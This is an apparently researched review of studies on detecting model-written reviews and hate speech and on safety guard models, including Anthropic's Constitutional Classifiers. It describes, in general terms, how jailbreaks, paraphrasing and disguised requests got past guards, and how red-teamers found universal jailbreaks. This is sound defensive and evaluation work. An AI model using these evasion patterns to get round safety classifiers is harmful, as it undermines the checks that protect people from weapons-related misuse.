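The people flagged human-written and model-written reviews about equally often, so their overall accuracy was 50.8%, barely better than chance. The language models mostly accepted reviews as real, and the ones they flagged were more often human-written. Grok-3 classified all 50 reviews as real. The o1 model flagged about 1% of the reviews it had written. DeepSeek-R1 caught the most fakes, 31%, but it also flagged 61% of the human-written reviews.

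The people and the models relied on different clues. People were suspicious of high ratings, which helped them spot highly rated fakes but misled them about highly rated genuine reviews. The models tended to judge longer reviews as genuine, so they did better on long human-written reviews and worse on long model-written ones. Tone similarly improved verdicts on one class of news and harmed those on the other.

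These results are limited to 50 reviews, one product category and models from early 2025, and none of the judges had trained on examples. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salminen and others in which a trained classifier recognised model-written reviews well, although people struggled. They also cite later work suggesting that such classifiers may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Phishing detectors had the same weakness.

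The larger problem is that the experiment counts only model-written reviews as fake. The department estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping sites is probably fake by its own definition. If that rate applied to the Amazon sample, two or three of the 25 "real" reviews would be fakes written by people, and a perfect score on the test would require labelling them real.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to automated fraud unless they can reliably verify purchases. A language model can write a convincing review of a kettle but can't add a purchase to the shop's records. Verification makes each fake review more expensive, though a seller can still pay people to buy the product and praise it. Sites can also look for groups of accounts that keep reviewing the same sellers' products, a pattern that rewording the reviews wouldn't hide.

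### Training on model-written hate speech

Hate speech is better suited to text classifiers because much of the harm is in the words. The label depends on whether a text attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, and a slur is often direct evidence that it does. Wording can still mislead, because some hateful statements contain no offensive words and some harmless ones contain many.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used a language model in *ToxiGen* to address a flaw in human-written training data. People who post hate speech name the groups they attack, so a classifier trained on their posts can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. In one collection, over 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic. A classifier that learns this association will flag harmless posts about minorities and miss hatred expressed in polite language.

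The researchers had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half harmless for each group. About 98% contained no profanity or slurs. People rated a sample of 792 statements, and for 90.5% of them, most raters thought a human was the writer. Since a model wrote both the toxic and the harmless statements, and both mention the same groups, a classifier cannot infer the label from authorship or from a group's name. The news detectors in the first study by Su and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

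Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two existing classifiers further on these statements and tested them on three collections of human-written hate speech. The table shows the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
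| ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen (model-written) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Model-written examples improved both classifiers on all three human-written sets, but scores on those sets were still modest. The gains on GPT-3's own statements were much larger, so part of what the classifiers learned was probably specific to GPT-3.

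The training labels were also imperfect. The researchers labeled each statement toxic or harmless according to which kind they had asked for, and nobody checked most of the labels. In a small test of their standard method, people agreed with the label for 95% of the statements meant to be harmless but only 68% of those meant to be toxic. Training on cleaner labels might have helped more.

### Moderation classifiers on newer models' text

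More recently, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *HateBench* how well existing classifiers detect model-written hate speech without extra training. They collected 7,838 texts about 34 groups from six language models, using some prompts meant to bypass the models' safety training. Two researchers labelled each text as hateful or harmless, and a third settled disagreements. The team ran eight classifiers on these texts and on human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table shows F1, averaged over the two classes, for the four classifiers that did best on model-written text overall.

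| Classifier | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

All eight classifiers did better on the model-written texts than on the human-written posts. The two sets had different sources and labellers, so authorship may not explain the difference. These results give no evidence that model-written hate speech is harder to catch in general.

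GPT-4 looks like an exception, and Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers lose effectiveness on newer models. But their figures suggest that Perspective's F1 score fell by a quarter from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because of false alarms. Perspective wrongly flagged about 19% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 54% of GPT-4's. Those rates, combined with the F1 scores and the number of texts in each class, imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hate speech and about 98% of GPT-4's.

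About 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and GPT-4 often swore for emphasis while praising a group. The prompts used to bypass the safety training may have caused much of this swearing, so GPT-4's everyday writing would probably produce fewer false alarms. A classifier that treats swearing as a sign of hatred is like the phishing detectors that relied on persuasion cues, which were just as common in harmless model-written mail.

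Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and largely confirmed its results. F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 on the original model-written texts and from 0.47 to 0.66 on human-written posts. They also collected new texts from nine models. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced no hate speech this time, even with the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 before, so the study could not measure how well classifiers would catch hate speech from them. Attackers can still use other models, and Mistral's open model produced the most hate speech.

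The new labels are less reliable than the old ones because GPT-5-mini supplied most of them. In a check of 900 texts, it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and it was three times as likely to call a harmless text hateful as to call a hateful text harmless. OpenAI's newest moderation classifier performed best on these texts. Becker and colleagues suspect this is partly because OpenAI also made the model that supplied the labels.

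The old problem with group names remained. Shen and colleagues found that "gay" affected the classifications of Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate more than any other word. Becker and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to maximize its overall F1. At that threshold, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including a statement by someone glad to be gay. That is more texts than the models had written about any one group, so these were probably human-written posts. The problem disappeared at the thresholds from the original study.

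## Guard models for chatbots tested on human-written and synthetic prompts

A guard model is a safety classifier that screens the prompts people send to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. Developers have language models write many of the prompts for training and testing guards, because writing thousands of disturbing requests by hand is slow and upsetting. A guard trained on these prompts may miss requests that are worded differently, as some phishing filters do. It may also learn to recognise synthetic text instead of harm, like the news detectors that flagged true stories because ChatGPT had paraphrased them.

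### What a guard sees and how it learns

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, so it can stop a dangerous request early but has to judge it without seeing the reply. An output classifier reads the reply. Many output guards also see the prompt (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025, *Guarding the Meaning*), but they are instructed to judge only the reply, so they should pass a refusal that follows a dangerous question.

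Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for open guards, which anyone can download and run. It is a language model that Meta trained further to compare a message with a list of harm categories and output a verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a newer guard from the company Astroware AI, gives the standard training loss for such models. For a one-word label it is

loss = −ln P(correct label | message)

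A guard's loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as the probability it gives the correct label rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Any feature that tends to accompany the label in the training data can lower the loss, including the style of whoever wrote the examples.

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the Llama Guard and WildGuard developers collected and labelled existing examples, the Qwen3Guard developers added synthetic ones, and the PolyGuard developers added machine translations. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes two widely used collections: ToxicChat, which has about 10,000 real user queries, and WildGuard's, which has 92,000 labelled examples.

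Synthetic examples are often based on human-written ones. To train a guard at Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, had experts write examples of each risk and then used language models to vary the subject, setting and tone. They warn that synthetic data may lack the complexity and noise of real messages. *ExpGuard* (2026) provides some evidence for keeping human text. Its training data included 27,887 human-written examples and 8,859 from real use. Removing both sets significantly lowered the guard's scores on public benchmarks, although it also made the training set smaller.

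### Why one guard passed 56% of NodeSyn's self-harm queries

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed guards on three sets of queries about self-harm. People wrote one set, a language model wrote the "generic" set from a short instruction, and the researchers' own system, also called NodeSyn, produced the third. The table shows the share of queries that each guard judged safe.

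| Guard | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

Guard B let through about four times as many NodeSyn queries as human-written ones. Machine authorship alone can't explain this, because a model also wrote the generic queries, and Guard B caught slightly more of those than of the human-written ones. Guard C caught almost all of them.

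Rashid and colleagues attribute the guards' results to the complexity of their queries. NodeSyn divides a subject into three levels of increasingly narrow topics, searches for published research on each, and notes which groups of people it affects. A model then writes queries that combine a topic with a group. To test whether the detail mattered, the researchers compared queries built from two levels with queries built from all three. On average, chatbots gave unsafe replies to 13.8% of the two-level queries and 16.5% of the three-level ones. But there are no guard results for the two-level queries, so we don't know whether the extra detail affected the guards.

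It is at least as likely that many NodeSyn queries were milder requests. The instruction for the generic set was to write a query that would test a safety filter. NodeSyn's instruction was to write prompts reflecting the concerns of particular groups, which for self-harm included researchers and healthcare professionals. A nurse's question about how to assess a patient's old injuries, for example, is about self-harm but is not harmful, and a guard should let it through.

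The checks on the data don't rule this out. Reviewers checked whether queries were relevant to self-harm and found that about 2% were not, but the paper reports no check of whether each query was harmful. The researchers also reviewed 700 automatic ratings of chatbot replies and found 60 errors (8.57%), but those ratings don't cover whether a guard should have blocked the query.

The human-written set raises the opposite doubt. It came from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts, and some of those posts may have been pleas for help. Under rules like HaloGuard's, which class a request for support as harmless, any pleas among the 86% of human-written queries that Guard B flagged would be false positives. The figures may therefore overstate Guard B's performance on the human-written set and understate it on NodeSyn's.

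### Tests with clearer labels

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reduced this ambiguity by excluding borderline prompts. Two of the researchers approved each of its 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. A language model wrote 380 of the harmful prompts, and the rest were written by hand or taken from existing collections. Of the 24 guards and general-purpose models tested, 20 caught a larger share of the synthetic prompts than of the other harmful ones, and the median difference was 2.8 percentage points.

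A model had filtered the synthetic prompts before the researchers saw them, which may have favoured prompts that models easily recognise. Still, the result does not suggest that machine authorship makes a clearly harmful prompt harder to catch. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found something similar for hate speech, with moderation models averaging an F1 of 0.92 on a GPT-written test set, while OpenAI's tool reached at most 0.73 on offensive tweets.

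Synthetic prompts can also inflate a particular guard's score. In an early run, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and led by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written the 380 synthetic prompts among them. Waibl and colleagues then had a model that wasn't part of the test paraphrase those prompts. Ministral's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Since about a third of the harmful prompts were synthetic, the three-point overall drop implies a drop of roughly nine points on the synthetic ones.

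Wording can affect a guard's verdict even when the author stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase chatbot replies, then ran the versions through six open guards. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard confidently rated safe had any paraphrase that it rated unsafe. Of the replies it confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. The higher figures may rest on very few replies, since several are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The small model also checked whether its own paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of them may have actually removed the harm.

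To make the guards more consistent, the researchers trained them to give every version of a reply nearly the same score, much as SheepDog does for news. Using the average score as the target pushed the guards towards rating everything safe. A target closer to the main cluster of scores worked better, cutting the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, while accuracy on human-labelled replies stayed level or rose slightly.

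The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of replies whose verdict changed fell from 58% to 37% among confidently unsafe replies but rose from 6% to 10% among confidently safe ones.

### Training prompts that are too clean

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes synthetic prompts as often too grammatical, too explicit and too uniform. A classifier trained on them can learn these traits instead of the safety rules. The developers ran into a version of this problem when they added other languages. At first they translated only the harmful prompts, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

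Ilin and colleagues had a different problem. They rewarded a model for generating prompts that were difficult for their classifier. The model began to write harmful text when they wanted harmless text and vice versa, so the prompts were difficult because their labels were wrong.

As a remedy, HaloGuard starts with a written set of 46 policies, an approach borrowed from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and divides them into 2,940 narrow topics. For each new example, the system retrieves a prompt from a pool of real and benchmark messages, and the generating model imitates that prompt's length, tone and vocabulary. The model writes prompts in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and many words but have different purposes. For example, a harmful prompt about arson might be paired with one about how fire investigators detect accelerants.

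If both prompts in a matched pair mention accelerants, a guard model can't infer the label from that word alone or from a style the prompts share. ToxiGen had a similar safeguard for hate speech.

The full collection has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary. The developers put each prompt, its twin and all their translations together in either the training data or the test data. This avoids the leak that inflated early results on DataPhish.

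The smaller of HaloGuard's two versions, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks. The best rival, a guard about nine times as large, averaged 87.0. HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The table compares its F1 on each benchmark with the best score among the eight rivals, and shows which benchmarks the developers list as sources of example prompts.

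| Benchmark | Listed as a source of examples | Best rival | HaloGuard 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | yes | 75.6 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | yes | 88.9 | 95.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | no | 81.0 | 83.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | yes | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | no | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | no | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Aegis | yes | 91.4 | 86.7 |

The two largest gains are on benchmarks that also supplied training examples. The developers used only the training portions, so the guard wasn't trained on the test questions, but it was trained on prompts in the same style. The main results include no version trained without the examples or without the pairs, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

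The developers also reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's errors and blamed 51.5% of them on wrong benchmark labels. One benchmark counted a request for a joke about men as harmful. Correcting these labels lowered the share of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%. The review is evidence that the labels are unreliable, but the correction favours HaloGuard. The reviewers applied HaloGuard's own rules and looked only at its errors, so they would not have found cases where it agreed with a wrong label.

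False positives are a more serious limit. If a chatbot received a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them were harmful, HaloGuard would, at the benchmark rates, catch about 905 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 43,000 others. The false positive rate may be lower on everyday prompts, because some benchmarks include harmless prompts that look dangerous. It was much higher in a test covering several languages, where the smaller version wrongly flagged 22% of harmless English prompts, 63% of those in Southeast Asian languages and 69% of those in Indian languages. Translating both sides of each pair did not fully fix this difference between languages.

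### Familiar prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The published totals allow only a range for recall, because the results don't separate out the ten new harmless prompts. Errors on harmless prompts are combined across both sets and include responses that the test couldn't read as a verdict.

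| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4.1% |
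| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |

The first three guards caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its recall hardly changed even though its accuracy fell by 26 points. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may suit real use better because its accuracy fell least. But it got about half of the harmful prompts and a third of the harmless ones wrong, and in 11% of its responses it answered like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict.

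Benchmark contamination could explain some of the lost recall. If a guard's training data included the public prompts, the guard could recognise them without having learned a general rule. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination. Some overlap in style between training and test prompts is deliberate. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guard from the games company Roblox whose developers added a public benchmark's training queries to their own data. Testing on the held-out part of the same benchmark is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to how the guard performs on prompts from elsewhere.

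Many of the new prompts also placed a request in a plausible professional setting, while the public ones tended to be openly harmful. One of the new prompts is a question about a company's process for accessing its vendor database, which either a fraudster or a supplier might ask. As with NodeSyn, a guard may pass such a prompt because the text alone contains little evidence of harm.

*BELLS-O* suggests that the kind of request matters a lot. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the benchmark's 1,100 harmful prompts, with no false positives among the 300 harmless ones. About 680 of the harmful prompts were new, written by the researchers or a language model. Even if all the misses were among those 680, the guard caught about 92% of them, so its performance can't have depended entirely on having seen the prompts before. Waibl and colleagues used only clear-cut prompts and counted Qwen3Guard's middle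 verdict, "controversial", as harmful, which probably also helped. Zero errors on 300 harmless prompts is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for the detector protectai-v2, from a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data to an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation. The detector may instead recognise the form of known attacks and miss plain harmful requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found this weakness in LLM Guard, a Protect AI product. LLM Guard caught no more than 3.3% of direct requests in any of 11 harm categories, while Llama Guard 4 caught between 43% and 87%.

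*GuardNet* treats JailbreakBench as unseen, while Young's study treats it as public. Whether a prompt is new to a guard depends on when developers built the guard and what they trained it on, so a benchmark that tests one guard fairly may include prompts that another was trained on.

A detector that relies on the form of an attack will also flag harmless requests in the same form. Waibl and colleagues tested this by wrapping harmless questions in text typical of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks (95.3%) but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

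### Evidence beyond a single prompt

An email filter can use the reputation of the server that sent a message. A single prompt has no comparable history, but the chatbot provider knows which account sent it. An ambiguous question may look suspicious if the same account has already tried many times to get the same dangerous information, and the provider can then limit the account or ask a person to review it.

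Checking more of a conversation gives a guard more chances to make a mistake. HaloGuard divides a long conversation into overlapping sections and flags the whole conversation if any section looks unsafe. A conversation of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, needs about four sections. If each section had an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, about 16% of harmless conversations of that length would be flagged. The developers intend this method mainly for later review, where a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user.

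Besides the prompt, the chatbot's reply may be the best evidence for a guard model to check. A user can reword a dangerous request, but the reply must still contain dangerous instructions to be useful. Chatbot replies are always model-written, so an output classifier doesn't face a shift from human to machine authors, though it may encounter text from an unfamiliar model. In *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard flagged 95.8% of harmful replies and none of the 300 harmless ones. One model wrote all the replies and one paraphraser reworded them, so results on other chatbots could differ.

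If an input classifier missed 60% of dangerous requests and an output classifier missed 10% of the harmful replies that followed, only 6% would get past both. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the same guard model is used for both.

An output classifier also needs rules that cover the harm in question. In the NodeSyn test, the automatic rater judged about 16% of the replies on self-harm unsafe, while the three guards flagged between 0.6% and 4.2%. The rater could mark a reply as risky for not offering sources of help. Guard C's rule covered content that could harm someone, such as instructions for suicide, so leaving out a helpline number did not by itself violate the rule.

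## Constitutional Classifiers, trained on model-written attacks from the start

Spam and phishing filters are usually trained on human-written attacks and later used against model-written ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reversed this order for a set of safety classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the attacks for the training data, then paid people to try to get past the trained classifiers.

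The classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get past that training with a specially designed prompt, called a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with *universal* jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is of little use.

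### From written rules to training examples

The team began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, cooking and household cleaning products. It also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing scams, because this classifier is not meant to flag them.

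The team then turned the list into training data:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes prompts covering the categories on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each prompt, and an automatic check removes any refusals.
3. Further processing multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An example can go through several of these changes and keeps its label throughout.
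4. The team adds harmless prompts and replies from outside contractors to keep false positives down.
5. The team trains two language models on the collection, one to judge prompts and one to judge replies.

The team can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks. More training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers generally improved detection.

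Including the model-written harmless examples improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, compared with using only the contractors' harmless text. Sharma and colleagues think these examples teach the classifier where the boundary between harmful and harmless text lies. They may also help because, without them, the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources, and a classifier could have learned to tell the sources apart instead, as some fake-news detectors did.

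The team also trained an early prototype on attacks that a language model had devised from descriptions of known jailbreaks. They left this data out of a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. Ilin and colleagues had a similar problem with wrong labels.

### Scoring a reply while Claude writes it

The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier, because users see a reply while Claude is still writing it. The output classifier therefore has to score the reply after every token (a word or part of a word) and stop the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold.

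The training label covers the complete reply, so the classifier learns to predict that label from each unfinished version:

loss = Σ −ln P(correct label | reply up to token t) + λ × (loss for predicting the next token)

The sum runs over every position t in the reply. The second term maintains the model's general language ability, and λ sets its weight.

In use, a single high score ends the reply, and a low score afterwards can't bring it back. The verdict therefore depends on the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by gradually replacing each token's own probability, p(t), with the running maximum:

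P(harmful | reply up to token t) = (1 − ω) × p(t) + ω × max( p(1), …, p(t) )

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. If the four tokens of a harmless reply get harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, only the second counts as a serious error at ω = 0. At ω = 1, the loss uses the running maximum, so the third and fourth tokens also count as 0.7. This penalizes a brief false alarm much more heavily. The team didn't use the running maximum from the start because doing so made training less stable.

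In a test of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, Constitutional Classifiers blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, or 1.2% of all attempts, the output classifier stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared.

### An automated test with unfamiliar attacks

For their main automated test, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with combinations of jailbreaks and text transformations. They built a set of 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from the training data. They kept only prompts that could get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so an attempt couldn't fail just because the disguise had made the question unintelligible.

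Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper.

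The classifiers would affect chemists more than the average user. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam. The average false-positive rate can therefore be low even if the rate is high for people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden subject.

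Held-out techniques test the classifiers on unfamiliar attacks better than more examples from the training source would. But the same team devised both the training variations and the test attacks, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own jailbreak collection. Nobody rewrote a prompt after the classifiers blocked it, so the 4.4% doesn't estimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

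The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar techniques also made Claude's answers worse, which made them look more suspicious. They also note that the techniques were new to the input classifier, but Claude's replies may have resembled those the output classifier had trained on. An attack that didn't make Claude's answers worse might be harder to catch.

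### People against the prototype

Before building the version used in the automated test, the team ran a two-month competition against the prototype. The team invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

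Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by that standard. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant got six across all of their reports. One report at first looked like a complete success because a software bug kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

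Unlike the automated evaluation, this test used participants who knew how the system worked, could change their prompts after each failure, and usually received feedback on a first submission before trying again. They could also use techniques that a language model hadn't generated. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too many false alarms for any company to deploy it. A threshold that strict also leaves an attacker few ways to word a request.

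The team also replayed a random tenth of the competition prompts against several versions of Claude. Claude with only its normal safety training gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. This is the most direct evidence that training on model-written attacks carries over to human-written ones. The 14% baseline was low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. An improved version of the classifiers did even better on these prompts while wrongly refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but the participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype.

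Sharma and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how much partial answers would help someone with a 50-step task. They assumed that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant's results, they assumed that the guarded model gives full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

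0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰), compared with 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) for an unguarded model. That is tens of thousands of times lower, and the paper's simulation gives a median reduction of 100,000 times. The estimate assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again. A universal jailbreak would violate the first assumption, because it would give detailed answers at every step.

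### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and made more than 300,000 attempts.

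Participants put in about as much effort as in the earlier competition, but this time they beat the classifiers. The questions and participants were different, and the system may also have been less strict than the prototype. Anthropic doesn't give the system's refusal rate.

The challenge was easier for attackers than real misuse would be in two ways. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain on what it found. However, a government weapons programme could put far more effort into an attack than people working for a week for a $20,000 prize.

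### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Most attacks that succeeded against the first generation disguised the request or the answer, or exploited weaknesses in the grading. The disguises worked partly because each classifier checked only the request or only the answer. For example, the reply "Yes, but double the second amount" could be about a cake or a weapon, depending on the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the reply in the context of the prompt while Claude is writing. The existing input classifier already did this well, so it needed no special training.

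Paid testers attacked this system, two later versions and a rebuilt copy of the first generation. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
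|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides cut the rate of vulnerabilities by about half, but the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the final system's advantage could be luck. The evidence for reading both sides is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. This comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different versions of Claude and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

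Paid testers found four universal jailbreaks for the first generation, after 27 hours on average, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the last two systems. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and give no result for the same experts against the final system. The paid testers' failure to find universal jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand attackers with more skill or better tools.

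As with spam, disguising an attack also makes it less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of GPQA questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32% and 49% under two of the disguises. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Cheap screening first

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the first generation. To reduce that, the team added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

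The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the larger one uses 3 units per exchange, the two-stage arrangement uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, and the total fell by a factor of 5.4.

A false alarm at the first stage uses only some extra computing, because the user sees a refusal only if both stages raise an alarm. The team could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag most of the attacks in its internal test data. The threshold needs to be low because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

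In this arrangement, the first stage accounts for 77% of the computation (1 of the 1.3 units), so further reductions had to come from there. The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which reuses the many internal values, called activations, that Claude already computes for each token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as a naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of words. In an example with one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small classifier needs about 8 billion.

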